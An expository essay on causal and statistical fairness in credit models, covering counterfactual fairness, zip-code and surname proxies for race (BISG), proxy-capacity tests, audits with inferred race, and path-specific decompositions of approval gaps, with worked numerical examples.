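Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They write that the list of protected attributes should normally include the attribute's own causes, a looser form of the convention that Plečko and Bareinboim criticise. Adding family history (C) to the list does identify the zip-code model as unfair. But in the religious hiring case, where education influenced belief, the same step would make education a protected attribute, and an employer could no longer hire on it. Silva, one of the original co-authors, says in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*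 (2024) that extending the list was never a requirement. The passage came out of a discussion with conference reviewers, and he now thinks the heading should have said that the definition allows the use of the attribute's causes. He regards the choice of which attributes to protect as a value judgement that people make before they apply the definition. That is a reasonable position, but it means that a lender can pass by leaving family history off the list.

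The zip-code model also bears on a dispute about whether counterfactual fairness differs from demographic parity, the much simpler requirement that predictions have the same distribution in every group. Rosenblatt (2022) argues in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two are basically equivalent. The zip-code model, however, is counterfactually fair but violates demographic parity, because its average scores differ by 4.6 points between groups. Silva argues more generally that the two criteria differ when the inputs include variables that precede the protected attribute. He also shows that demographic parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness. A lender could equalize the distributions by ranking people within their own group, but no data can show whether a given person would have had the same rank in the other group.

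### A path that the inputs open

In the first world, the past decisions were unfair but the model passes the causal tests. Outcomes can also be fair while the model is unfair. Chiappa and Isaac describe a music degree with a test at the start (T) and a test at the end (Y). Unmeasured musical aptitude (M) raises both scores. The examiners at the first test mark women down, while the final test is fair. In the graph A → T ← M → Y, the first test is a collider, so gender (A) and the final score are uncorrelated.

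Predicting the final score from the first test opens this path. Among students with the same first score, the women have more aptitude on average, because they reached it despite the examiners' penalty. A model that uses only the first score gives them all the same prediction, so the examiners' bias remains in its predictions.

A linear example shows the size of the effect. Let A be +1 for men and −1 for women, in equal numbers, and let aptitude M have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose T = M + 0.5A and the final score is Y = M. The best weight for T alone is 1/1.25 = 0.8, which gives Ŷ = 0.8M + 0.4A. On average, men's predictions are 0.8 higher than women's, although their final scores are equal. If the model also receives gender, the best formula is Ŷ = T − 0.5A = M. Including gender cancels the examiners' penalty and makes the predictions exactly right for everyone.

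Kusner and colleagues give a similar example. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more likely to crash. An insurer that prices by car colour overcharges members of that race, and adding race as an input to a linear model fixes the problem. In both examples the protected attribute influences an input, so there is a causal path from the attribute to the prediction. The usual causal tests therefore detect the unfairness in these examples, but not in the zip code case.

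### What a predictor adds to a gap

In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) work out when a predictor adds unfairness that the outcomes did not contain. They measure it with introduced total variation, which is the size of the gap between two groups' average predictions (Ŷ) minus the size of the gap between their average outcomes (Y). A positive value means the predictor has widened the gap.

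In this version of the music test, there are equal numbers of men and women, and half of each have high aptitude. On the final test, 95% of high-aptitude students and 5% of the others pass. On the first test, every high-aptitude man passes, but only 90% of high-aptitude women do. A model trained on the first test alone predicts a 90.5% chance of passing the final for students who passed the first test, and about 10% for those who failed it. Men's average prediction is then 4 points higher than women's, although both pass the final at the same rate, so the introduced total variation is 0.04.

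Ashurst and colleagues then ask which graphs make this possible for a model that predicts as well as its inputs allow. If the designer may choose any measure of error, some input must have an open path to the protected attribute and also help to predict the outcome even when the other inputs are known. Most realistic models meet that condition. Under well-behaved measures such as squared error, for which the best prediction is the average outcome given the inputs, the protected attribute must also not be an input, and it must still have an open path to the outcome when the inputs are held fixed. Roughly, this last condition means that knowing a person's race would still improve the prediction.

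In the lending example, the third world fails the last condition, because race adds no information about approvals once the zip code is known. The first and second worlds meet all of the conditions, but the model's gap is still smaller than the real one, by 15.4 points in the first and 2.6 in the second. Meeting the conditions shows only that a widened gap is possible for some choice of numbers, so a graph can rule out a widened gap, but finding one requires data. Ashurst and colleagues generated random six-variable models and found an introduced gap above 0.01 in 20% of the 1,000 that met the broad condition and 16% of the 1,000 that met the stricter ones.

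The measure of error matters a great deal, as the threshold did earlier. In another of their examples, applicants with maths degrees pass a hiring test 51% of the time and those with statistics degrees 49%. A model that must predict pass or fail, and is scored only on how often it is right, predicts that all the maths graduates will pass and none of the statistics graduates will. Since 80% of the men and 20% of the women studied maths, a gap of 1.2 points between the actual pass rates of men and women becomes a gap of 60 points in the predictions.

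Under squared error and similar measures, giving the model the protected attribute always removes the incentive to widen the gap. This has a downside even in the music example. Predictions for women who failed the first test rise from 10% to 14%, but predictions for women who passed it fall slightly, from 90.5% to 90.3%. The remedy also depends on fair outcomes. In the first lending world, a model that receives race gives the zip code no weight and copies the officers' full 20-point penalty. In the second world, race is evidence about family history, so the model would give two applicants from the same zip code scores 3.4 points apart because of their race, although race had never influenced an approval. A lender could train a model with race and then remove its contribution, but that is a different remedy from just adding the input.

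### Why the degree case looks worse than the zip-code case

Ashurst and colleagues also give an example that almost exactly matches the first world. Human reviewers score résumés out of habit and prejudice. They give maths and statistics degrees 5 points each, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. The model's only input is the degree. Because men hold 80% of the maths degrees and women hold 80% of the statistics degrees, the model scores maths at 5.6 and statistics at 4.4. Statistics gets a lower score because more of its graduates are women.

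The overall gap shrinks here as well, from 2 points to 0.72, so introduced total variation would not reveal a problem. Ashurst and colleagues therefore compare Y and Ŷ one path at a time. The effect of gender through the degree is zero for the reviewers and 0.72 for the model, so the model introduced this effect. They warn auditors not to label this path fair just because a degree is a sensible criterion. They add that a developer who trains a model to block the direct effect of gender risks moving that effect onto a path that everyone considers fair.

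The lending model does the same thing with race and zip code. The comparison by path would not detect this, because it covers only paths that lead out of the protected attribute. It detects the résumé case because gender influences the choice of degree, whereas race and zip code share a cause. This difference hardly makes the lending model better than the résumé model, since both turn an evaluator's prejudice into a penalty on something the evaluator never cared about.

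One fix would be to extend the comparison to back-door paths. In the first world, the spurious effect is zero for past approvals and 4.6 points for the scores, so the model introduced all of it. In the third world, it is 4.6 points for both. The second world is harder to interpret, because the spurious effect falls from 7.2 points to 4.6 even though the model gives the zip code an influence it did not have before.

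Grabowicz and colleagues avoid that difficulty by ignoring paths and comparing each input's influence on Ŷ with its influence on Y. In their definition, discrimination is induced through an input if the two influences differ and the input is associated with the protected attribute. This applies whether race affects the zip code, the zip code affects race, or both have a common cause. The published wording starts from a process free of discrimination, but that can't be quite what they mean, because the clerks in their own loan example discriminate directly.

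Of the tests discussed here, this one works best for the first world, where the zip code had no influence on past approvals but has 9.6 points of influence on the score. It also finds nothing in the third world, where the influence is 9.6 points on both. In the second world it gives the same positive result as in the first, although race played no part in the officers' decisions. An auditor might want that, because the zip code is still standing in for something else, but it means a positive result doesn't prove that racial bias got into the model. Grabowicz and colleagues assume that the analyst has measured every common cause, which an analyst in the second world has not done.

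They also ran simulations. In one, the outcome depended on A and two other inputs, and they raised the correlation between A and the first input from 0 to 1. As the correlation rose, that input gained more influence in a model trained without A. In another, the outcome depended only on the second input, which had a correlation of 0.5 with A. They trained several models under constraints meant to make the predictions fairer, and these models gave growing influence to the first input, even though it had no effect on the outcome. Using the first input to offset the second let the models rely more on the second, and so predict better, without breaking the constraint. Trying to make a model fair can therefore give weight to an irrelevant proxy.

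Tschantz calls the pattern in the first world "substituting", meaning that the model uses the proxy because the protected attribute was withheld. If the lender had supplied race, the model would have given the zip code no weight.

### The reply that the association is real

A lender could answer that its model only reflects the fact that applicants from the south got fewer loans, without implying that anyone did anything wrong.

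This works best in the third scenario, where the zip code did affect approvals by 9.6 points, each applicant's score equals their true chance of approval under the old practice, and the racial gap in scores is the same size as the real one. The model adds nothing to the old practice, so only that practice is left to dispute. If officers refused applicants from the south of the city because of where they lived, the model repeats redlining, and the lender needs the same kind of justification as the company that hired only from the north. If the south has a higher risk of flooding, and that was the officers' reason, the lender has a decent case.

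In the second world, the reply is partly right. The score is right on average within each zip code, and the racial gap in scores is smaller than the gap in past approvals. But a tenth of the people in each zip code have a family history that doesn't match it. Fifty southerners with C = 0 score 55.2%, although the officers approved 66% of people like them, and fifty northerners with C = 1 get an undeserved bonus. If inherited wealth is what matters, the lender should ask about wealth. The zip code is at best a stopgap, and its weight will become inaccurate as people move. If wealthier families moved south, the true association would weaken, but the model would keep penalising the new residents until somebody retrained it.

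The reply is inadequate because it is equally true in the first world, where Southerners also got fewer loans and the 55.2% is just as accurate. If a real association were enough to excuse a model, it would excuse one that had learned its zip-code penalty entirely from officers who discriminated by race. The lender has to explain why the association exists, and it can't do so from its records of zip codes and approvals alone, because they are identical in all three worlds.

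The reply gets stronger if Y is default instead of past approval. Prejudice can influence a loan officer's decision, but whether a borrower stops paying is closer to a plain fact. Suppose the first world described repayment, and Black borrowers repaid less often because employers laid them off first. Silva discusses a similar case, in which a business owner faces prejudice from the community where the business will operate. The risk of default is real, and a bank that ignores it may not be helping the owner. He calls it fatalism to stop there, since the owner is more likely to fail but not bound to. He adds that refusing the loan for the owner's good makes sense mainly because the owner bears the cost of failure, and suggests that governments or charities could share it, for instance through tax incentives for banks.

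Even with real defaults, the blind model assigns the risk to the wrong people. In this version of the first world, living in the south doesn't make anyone less likely to repay. Yet the model would penalize a white southerner for a risk he doesn't pose, and it would score a Black southerner lower than a Black northerner with exactly the same prospects. A lender that used race openly would predict better than one that used the zip code, which gives a blurred version of the same prediction, but few people would accept that accuracy as a defence.

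## How zip codes and other data reveal race

In the invented city, someone who guessed that every southern applicant was Black and every northern one white would have been right 74% of the time. Real lenders have much more data than zip codes, and each extra field can make the guess more accurate. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, whose work Zuiderveen Borgesius summarises, use the term redundant encoding for data in which other fields already reveal a person's membership in a protected group. In such data, those fields still reveal race after the race column is deleted.

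Data that seems unrelated to a personal trait can reveal it. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites a 2009 study that predicted which Facebook users were gay from the share of their friends who said they were gay. The US retailer Target reportedly worked out which customers were pregnant from their purchases of about 25 products. The tutoring company Princeton Review charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online service depending on the customer's area, and it was 1.8 times as likely to offer higher prices in areas with many Asian residents, regardless of income. Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks the company probably didn't intend to discriminate. It may just have found areas where people kept buying at a higher price.

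### Inferring race from a surname and an address

The best-documented way of estimating race from ordinary data comes from regulators. US lenders outside the mortgage market generally may not ask applicants about their race, so the agencies that check those lenders for discrimination have to estimate it. Staff at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises consumer lenders, explain their method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014). Marc Elliott and colleagues proposed BISG in 2009 and tested it on health insurance records.

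BISG starts with the surname. The census publishes a list of every surname that at least 100 people have, with the share of those people in each racial or ethnic group. The CFPB used the list from 2000, whose 151,671 surnames covered about 90% of the population. (The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) has 156,621.) If 22% of Smiths are Black, any Smith gets a starting probability of 22%. The analyst then finds the applicant's address on a census map and looks up what share of each group's national population lives in that area. Multiplying the two numbers for each group, and rescaling so that the results add up to 100%, gives the final probabilities. For a surname s, an area g and a group a,

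P(A = a | s, g) = P(A = a | s) × P(g | A = a) / Σ P(A = a′ | s) × P(g | A = a′), summed over all groups a′.

The CFPB's own example is a person called Smith who lives in California.

| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of the group living in California | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.0% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.6% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.4% |
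| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.8% |

The products add up to 8.06%, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The chance that this Smith is Black falls from 22.2% to 16.6% because California has 12% of all US adults but only 6% of Black adults. The chance that this Smith is Hispanic more than triples.

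The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. The CFPB points out that it would go wrong if Black people called Jones were especially likely to live in one neighbourhood. Relatives do often live near each other. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites Philip Greengard and Andrew Gelman's analysis of the resulting bias. Greengard and Gelman suggest replacing the assumption with counts of surnames by location from state voter files.

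### Zip codes and smaller areas

The CFPB used a state, a very crude area, only to keep the example simple. When it can match an applicant to an exact street address, it uses the census block group, the second-smallest census unit. Otherwise it uses the zip code.

Using block groups instead of zip codes can change the estimate for an individual a lot. Suppose a zip code consists of two block groups with 1,000 adults each. The first has 800 Black, 150 white and 50 Hispanic adults, and the second has 150 Black, 800 white and 50 Hispanic adults. With the same census figures as in the California example, a Smith in the first block group has a 90% chance of being Black, and a Smith in the second has a 24% chance. An analyst who knows only the zip code would estimate 63% for both.

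Zip codes don't capture segregation within their boundaries, and Carlson, Logan and Won's figures suggest that such segregation is a large part of the total. It is hard to say how much accuracy smaller areas add in practice, because the CFPB's accuracy test mixed block groups and zip codes and the agency published no separate results for the two.

### Accuracy by group

That test used 190,435 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 whose applicants had reported their race. The CFPB dropped another 26,363, almost all because the surname wasn't on the census list. The table gives the correlation between the estimated probability and the reported race. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group gets a higher probability of belonging to it than a randomly chosen non-member, so 50% is no better than random guessing.

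| Group | Surname only | Area only | Both (BISG) | Correct ranking with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 97% |
| Hispanic | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 94% |
| White | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 94% |
| Black | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 95% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 68% |
| Multiracial | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 68% |

Surnames are the main clue to whether an applicant is Asian or Hispanic. More than 98% of people named Xiong are Asian and more than 96% of people named Barajas are Hispanic, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017). Hispanic people also share common surnames more often than white people do. The ten most common surnames among Hispanic people cover 14.2% of them, while the top ten among white people cover only 4.4%, according to the bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the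 United States* (2026). A few surnames are nearly as informative about Black Americans, such as Washington, which was more than 87% Black in 2010. But address is the better clue for Black applicants because many have surnames that are also common among white people. About half a million Black Americans were named Smith in 2000, as were more than three times as many white Americans.

Even a method with a 95% ranking score makes many mistakes about individuals. Some analysts count a person as Black only if the estimated probability is at least 80%. In the CFPB's data, that rule correctly identifies 4,630 of the 11,871 Black applicants (39%) and wrongly includes 580 other people. The same cut-off identifies 65% of Hispanic applicants. One in eight Black applicants had an estimated probability of being Black below 10%. The CFPB uses the probabilities directly instead of a cut-off, but their sum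 overestimated the number of Black applicants by 20%, probably because the census describes the whole population and Black people make up a smaller share of mortgage applicants.

A model can reproduce part of a racial gap without classifying anyone by race. Suppose that loan officers had again created a 20-point gap by deciding on race alone, and that a blind model's inputs were as informative about race as the ones the CFPB tested. The share of the gap that survives is the squared correlation, so a model with only surname information would keep 3.2 of the 20 points, one with only area information would keep 6.7, and one with both would keep 9.8. Few lenders would put surnames in a credit model, but other fields can supply similar information.

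### Why segregation sets the strength of the signal

If every area had the same racial mix, each area would contain the same share of every racial group. That share would cancel out of the BISG formula, and an address would reveal nothing about a person's race.

With two groups, we can measure how far a real place is from that by taking the average Black share of the neighbourhoods where Black people live and subtracting the average Black share of the neighbourhoods where everyone else lives. The difference equals the squared correlation between a person's race and the racial mix of their neighbourhood. In the invented city, the average Black applicant lives in a zip code that is 61.5% Black and the average white applicant in one that is 38.5% Black. The difference is 0.23, the square of the 0.48 correlation found earlier.

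Logan and Stults found that in US metropolitan areas, the average Black resident lives in a neighborhood that is 41% Black, while the average white resident lives in one that is 9% Black. Ignoring other groups, this difference of 0.32 gives a correlation of about 0.57 between being Black and the Black share of one's neighborhood. The CFPB measured almost the same correlation, 0.58, using area alone, although its sample was quite different.

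A national lender's model can have different effects from city to city. A zip-code penalty falls mostly on one racial group in a segregated city, but about equally on all groups where neighbourhoods are well mixed. An audit of the national average could miss this difference.

### Several weak proxies against one strong one

For Black applicants, surname had a correlation of 0.40 with race and area had 0.58, but together they reached 0.70. The combined correlation is higher because surname and area are mostly independent of each other.

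Much weaker clues can also reveal race when combined. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are Black and half are white, and the lender has many yes-or-no fields, each of which is "yes" for 60% of Black applicants and 40% of white ones. Each field has a correlation of only 0.2 with race, so guessing race from one of them is right 60% of the time. If the fields are independent among people of the same race, guessing from the majority of 11 fields is right 75% of the time, which is more accurate than using the zip code in the invented city. With 25 fields the guess is right 85% of the time, and with 101 it is right about 98% of the time.

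Data fields often overlap, so combining them reveals less about race than it would if each were independent. A zip code, a local bank branch and a secondary school may all reflect the same neighbourhood, in which case the second and third add little. But modern credit models can have hundreds of inputs, so overlap doesn't do much to prevent them from inferring race.

This makes it hard to interpret the accuracy gained from a more flexible model with more data, since some of the gain may come from using legitimate information well and some from reconstructing race. A lender that has race on file, as mortgage lenders do, can separate the two by refitting both the old and the new model with race as an input. If the new model's advantage disappears, it came from inferring race. The advantage would disappear, for example, if loan officers had decided by race alone. It would survive if the new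 fields showed something useful, such as how steady an applicant's income is. Most real gains probably come from both.

### Testing a feature's proxy capacity

Lenders often screen their models' inputs one by one for features that reveal race. Proxy capacity, a term from Hilde Weerts and colleagues (2024), is the extent to which someone could recreate a protected attribute, such as race, from a feature. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) proposes a way to measure and reduce proxy capacity. He works for Upstart, an online lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

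Sharma looks at a feature's most revealing values instead of its average relationship with race. The analyst divides the values into regions, for example ten bands with equal numbers of records, and calculates the share of people in each who belong to the protected group. The feature counts as a proxy if the highest share reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all records, and B is how many times more common the region must be among group members than among others. With B = 19 and a group that makes up 20% of records, T is 82.6%. Using B keeps the standard of evidence the same for small and large groups. A fixed cut-off of 95% would require B = 19 for a group that makes up half the records but about 614 for one that makes up 3%, so it would miss most proxies for small minorities.

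He tried the test on 10,000 artificial records with proxies of known strength. In one feature, group members were clustered in a narrow range of values. At the strongest setting, the highest share was 91%, while the ordinary correlation with group membership was only 0.02. In another, only 1% of people had the revealing value, and the highest share was 92% with a correlation of 0.19. On a public census dataset, the test identified China, India and Vietnam as birthplaces that reveal Asian or Pacific Islander race. Being born in the United States scored higher than all three on mutual information, a common measure of association, because that measure also counts evidence that someone is *not* in the group.

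The test is good at finding features that nearly reveal a person's race, but a feature can pass it and still do harm. In the invented city, the southern zip code is 74% Black and half of all applicants are Black, which gives B = 2.85. That passes with a cutoff of 19, and even with 3, a very low cutoff for flagging a feature. Yet approving only applicants above a threshold based on that zip code produced a gap of 48 percentage points in approval rates. Real zip codes are easier to catch. If 12% of a lender's applicants are Black, a cutoff of 19 flags any zip code whose applicants are more than 72% Black, and some zip codes exceed that.

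The test is least reliable for zip codes, the best-known proxy, in markets where lenders lack race data. Most lenders outside the mortgage market have no record of race and would have to use BISG estimates instead. Sharma warns that the test fails if the feature being tested is one of the inputs to those estimates, as the zip code is.

### Adjusting a proxy instead of deleting it

Deleting a flagged feature also loses whatever it contributes to accuracy. Sharma instead trains a second model that calculates a correction for each person from the other features, and adds it to the flagged feature. Training lowers the highest share of group members in any region while keeping the corrections small. The second model needs race data only during training.

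In simulations with highly predictive features, every flagged feature passed the test after adjustment. The adjusted features kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy the originals had added.

Sharma also tried it on 2018 census data from California, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The test flagged education because people without a high-school diploma were disproportionately of "some other race". This group made up about 12% of the sample and 29% of those without a diploma. Education was a weak proxy, and the test flagged it only because he had lowered B to 3. One version of the adjustment cut the highest share from 29% to 16% and kept 77% of education's contribution to accuracy. Adding random noise kept only 11% of that contribution, while lowering the share to 26%. The result is encouraging, but it covers one feature and one group, and education contributed very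 little to this model's accuracy even before the adjustment.

The adjustment also has a weakness that more experiments wouldn't fix. The lender's model receives the adjusted feature along with all the other features the second model used to calculate the correction. A flexible enough model could therefore work out the correction, subtract it and recover the original feature, so the inputs together contain exactly as much information about race as they did before.

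Sharma acknowledges that his method tests only one feature at a time, and that several features can each pass the test and still reveal race together. The 60/40 fields in the earlier example each have B = 1.5, far below 19. But if an applicant's answers to eight such independent fields all point to the same race, the combined evidence is 1.5⁸, or about 26.

### Auditing with inferred race

Errors in inferred race also affect investigations of discrimination. In 2013, the CFPB and the Department of Justice ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million over its car loans, in the first of several cases that relied on estimated race. Republican staff on a House committee later called the approach "junk science".

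Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured how much such estimates can mislead. They used records of 1.85 million voters in 100 North Carolina zip codes, where the voter file includes self-reported race. They assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same zip code. They then inferred each voter's race from first name, surname and zip code, and labeled the voter with the most probable group.

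The method correctly labelled 91% of white voters but only 65% of Black voters, and it labelled 32% of Black voters as white. Xin and colleagues report an accuracy of 73.9% for Black voters, but that is the share of people labelled Black who are Black, not the share of Black voters labelled correctly.

| Extra monthly premium compared with white voters | Self-reported race | Expected from mixing alone | Inferred race |
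|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Others | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

Mislabelling mixes the groups, which makes gaps between them look smaller. Of the voters labelled Black, 22% were white, and 11% of those labelled white were Black. If the mislabelled voters had paid the average premium for their true race, the group labelled Black would have paid $2.08 more than actual white voters, and the group labelled white $0.37 more. The gap between the two labelled groups would have been $1.71, about a third smaller than the true gap.

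But the audit with inferred race gave a gap of $3.42, which is 29% too large. The errors are systematic because the method uses the zip code and tends to assign people to the group that dominates where they live. For every 100 Black voters a zip code had beyond the number expected from the state average, the method counted about 22 too many. (Xin and colleagues define this error with the opposite sign, but their published averages fit only this reading.) Premiums were also higher in zip codes with more Black voters. The method tends to label Black voters in low-premium, mostly white areas as white, and white voters in high-premium, mostly Black areas as Black, which widens the apparent gap.

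On a causal graph, the zip code is a common cause of the inferred race label and the price, so the audit has created a new back-door path between them. This path is unrelated to how the insurer treats Black drivers compared with their white neighbours.

After adjusting for age, gender and the zip code's income, poverty and unemployment, the estimated gap for Black voters was still 31% too large with inferred race, at $2.27 instead of the $1.74 found with self-reported race. The errors for Hispanic and Asian voters shrank to 5% or less. An auditor who has only inferred race can't tell which kind of error is larger, and so doesn't know whether the true gap is bigger or smaller than the estimate.

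These data probably exaggerate the second problem. Each voter's premium is an average for a zip code, age and gender, so location affects price unusually strongly. For a product whose price depends less on location, the mixing effect may outweigh it, and the audit would then understate the gap.

McCartan and Fisher offer a partial remedy, a statistical correction that cut the error by up to 84% when they estimated racial differences in party registration among North Carolina voters. The correction assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and location. That may be reasonable for party registration, but it would fail if a loan officer treated applicants differently because of their names. *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021) compared BISG with commercial demographic data for about half of the US credit population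 and concluded that the available data weren't good enough for the analysis.

### Names and dialect in language models

Someone who asks a language model for advice about a loan or a job gives it text instead of a fixed set of fields, and that text can include a name, an address and a dialect. There is older evidence that names alone can matter in automated systems. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who found that Google showed more ads suggesting an arrest record for searches of African-American-sounding names than for searches of white-sounding ones.

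The clearest evidence Sharma cites on language models concerns dialect. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models assigned systematically worse outcomes to speakers of African American English in hypothetical situations, based on their dialect alone. Kritee Kondapally and colleagues (2026) found that the bias grows when a model compares texts in different dialects side by side, as it would when ranking job applicants for an employer.

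A model could produce these results without inferring race, by learning to associate the dialect itself with worse outcomes, just as the lender's model learned a zip-code penalty without ever receiving race. The effect on the applicant is the same whether or not the model infers race.

Removing the proxy is harder here than in a credit model because the words that reveal an applicant's dialect also convey their meaning. Sharma suggests using a classifier to estimate how strongly a prompt reveals race, then rewriting the prompt to remove explicit references to race or convert it to standard English. He hasn't tested this, and he notes that researchers have done little to check whether such rewriting preserves what people meant. Bad rewrites would also burden people unequally, because only speakers of other dialects would have their words changed.

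## Measuring the non-causal share of a gap, and what the measure assumes

Even with perfect data on race, an audit yields only one number, the gap between two groups, which doesn't show how the gap arose. The causal explanation formula of Zhang and Bareinboim divides the gap into a direct effect of the protected attribute, an indirect effect through mediators, and a spurious effect along back-door paths. Researchers have split correlations by path since Sewall Wright's work on linear models in the 1920s, and the formula extends the idea to nonlinear relationships.

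Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 applicants in a city, half Black (A = 1) and half white (A = 0). Older institutions confined some applicants' families to the south of the city (C = 1) and let the rest choose where to live (C = 0). Estate agents today also steer Black buyers towards the south, whatever their family history.

| | Confined families (C = 1) | Other families (C = 0) |
|---|---|---|
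| Black applicants | 400, of whom 80% live in the south | 100, of whom 30% live in the south |
| White applicants | 100, of whom 70% live in the south | 400, of whom 20% live in the south |

In the north, loan officers approved 80% of white applicants and 70% of Black applicants. In the south, they approved 60% and 50%. Once the officers knew an applicant's address, family history did not affect their decisions. Overall, they approved 74% of white applicants and 56% of Black applicants, a gap of 18 percentage points.

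### From one group's rate to the other's

The formula goes from 74% to 56% by changing one thing at a time, starting with family history. White applicants got a loan 66% of the time if they came from confined families and 76% of the time otherwise. If 80% of them had come from confined families, as Black applicants did, their approval rate would have been 68%. The 6-point drop from 74% is the spurious effect. Black applicants, with their own family histories, would also have had a 68% approval rate if estate agents and loan officers had both treated them as white.

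Next, the Black applicants get their real addresses back, so that 70% of them live in the south, but the officers still judge them as white. The rate falls to 66%. This 2-point drop is the indirect effect, which here comes from steering. Finally, the officers judge them as Black, and the rate falls to 56%. This 10-point drop is the direct effect.

In symbols, let W stand for the mediators, which in this city means the zip code. Y(0) is the outcome a person would have had if someone had set their race to white. Y(0, W(1)) is the outcome if the decision-maker had treated the person as white while the mediators kept the values they take when the person is Black. Then

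Spurious effect = P(Y(0) | A = 1) − P(Y | A = 0)

Indirect effect = P(Y(0, W(1)) | A = 1) − P(Y(0) | A = 1)

Direct effect = P(Y | A = 1) − P(Y(0, W(1)) | A = 1)

Adding the three lines cancels the middle terms and leaves the total gap, P(Y | A = 1) − P(Y | A = 0). (Zhang and Bareinboim measure the direct effect in the opposite direction and subtract it, which comes to the same thing.)

Two of these quantities describe things that never happened. Yet ordinary data are enough to calculate them if the analyst has recorded all the common causes and mediators. The spurious effect becomes

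The non-causal part of the gap is Σ P(Y | A = 0, C = c) × [P(C = c | A = 1) − P(C = c | A = 0)], summed over the values c of C.

For the city, the non-causal part of the gap is 66% × (0.8 − 0.2) + 76% × (0.2 − 0.8) = −6 points. The calculation holds the white approval rate at each value of C fixed and finds how much the average changes when the mix of C values shifts from that of white applicants to that of Black applicants. The indirect effect is calculated the same way, but by shifting the mix of mediator values among people with the same C. The direct effect compares Black and white applicants with the same values of C and the mediators. These calculations require white applicants at every value of C found among Black applicants. The simulated religious hiring data lacked this kind of overlap.

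Splitting a gap into its parts can reveal effects that don't show up in the raw gap. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the gap between the groups was under one point only because a direct and an indirect effect of about 80 points each cancelled out.

The result also depends on which group's approval rates serve as the baseline. The calculation above uses white approval rates, and Zhang and Bareinboim give another version that uses those of the disadvantaged group. The two agree in a linear model, but otherwise they can differ a lot. Suppose the officers had approved 80% of all applicants in the north, but 60% of white and 40% of Black applicants in the south, and that zip code is the only common cause. The gap is now 22 points. With white approval rates as the baseline, 8 of those points are spurious. With Black approval rates, 16 are, because the approval rate in the south is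 40 points lower than in the north for Black applicants but only 20 points lower for white applicants. Neither baseline is more correct, so an audit that reports only one of them can mislead.

### The standard fairness model

These formulas require the analyst to know little about the graph beyond which variables are common causes and which are mediators. Plečko and Bareinboim used that fact to build a template called the standard fairness model. The analyst sorts every variable other than A and Y into C, the common causes, which A does not influence, or W, the mediators, which A may influence. The arrows are then always the same: A → W, A → Y, C → W, C → Y and W → Y, with a two-headed arrow between A and C, like the one they draw between race and location. Arrows within each group don't matter.

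A full causal graph of ten variables requires a judgement about each of 45 pairs, while the template requires only eight judgements, one for each variable besides A and Y. But the analyst has to assume that no unmeasured variable links the groups in any other way.

A lender may be able to justify using some of its common causes and not others, so a single spurious effect for the whole of C is often too coarse. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, divide it among the individual variables. They start from a slightly different measure, P(Y | A = a) − P(Y | do(A = a)), which compares the people who are in group a with the whole population if someone set everyone's attribute to a. They then put the common causes in causal order, C₁ to Cₖ, so that no variable comes before one of its own causes, and calculate

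Rᵢ = Σ P(Y | A = a, c₁, …, cᵢ) × P(c₁, …, cᵢ)

Rᵢ is the rate for group a after the analyst has reweighted its members to match the whole population on the first i common causes. R₀ is the group's actual rate, and Rₖ is the rate under the intervention. The contribution of Cᵢ is Rᵢ₋₁ − Rᵢ, which is how much the rate falls when the analyst adds Cᵢ to the reweighting.

They tried it on data about COMPAS, a commercial program that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend within two years. Sex and age were the common causes. The spurious effect for white defendants was −2.6 percentage points, give or take 0.4. Sex accounted for −0.4 of that and age for −2.2, or about 85%. White defendants were therefore slightly less likely to count as high-risk than the whole population would have been if everyone had been white, mainly because of their ages,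 which were presumably higher.

The causal order of the common causes affects how the spurious effect is divided among them. In an illustration by Plečko and Bareinboim, two common causes have the same direct influence on the outcome and the same association with the protected attribute, but one of them influences the other. The spurious effect works out to 0.24, of which 0.14 goes to the earlier variable and 0.10 to the later one, because the earlier variable's share includes its influence through the later one. Reversing the order isn't possible with ordinary data, because it would require knowing what value the later variable would have taken if the earlier one had been different.

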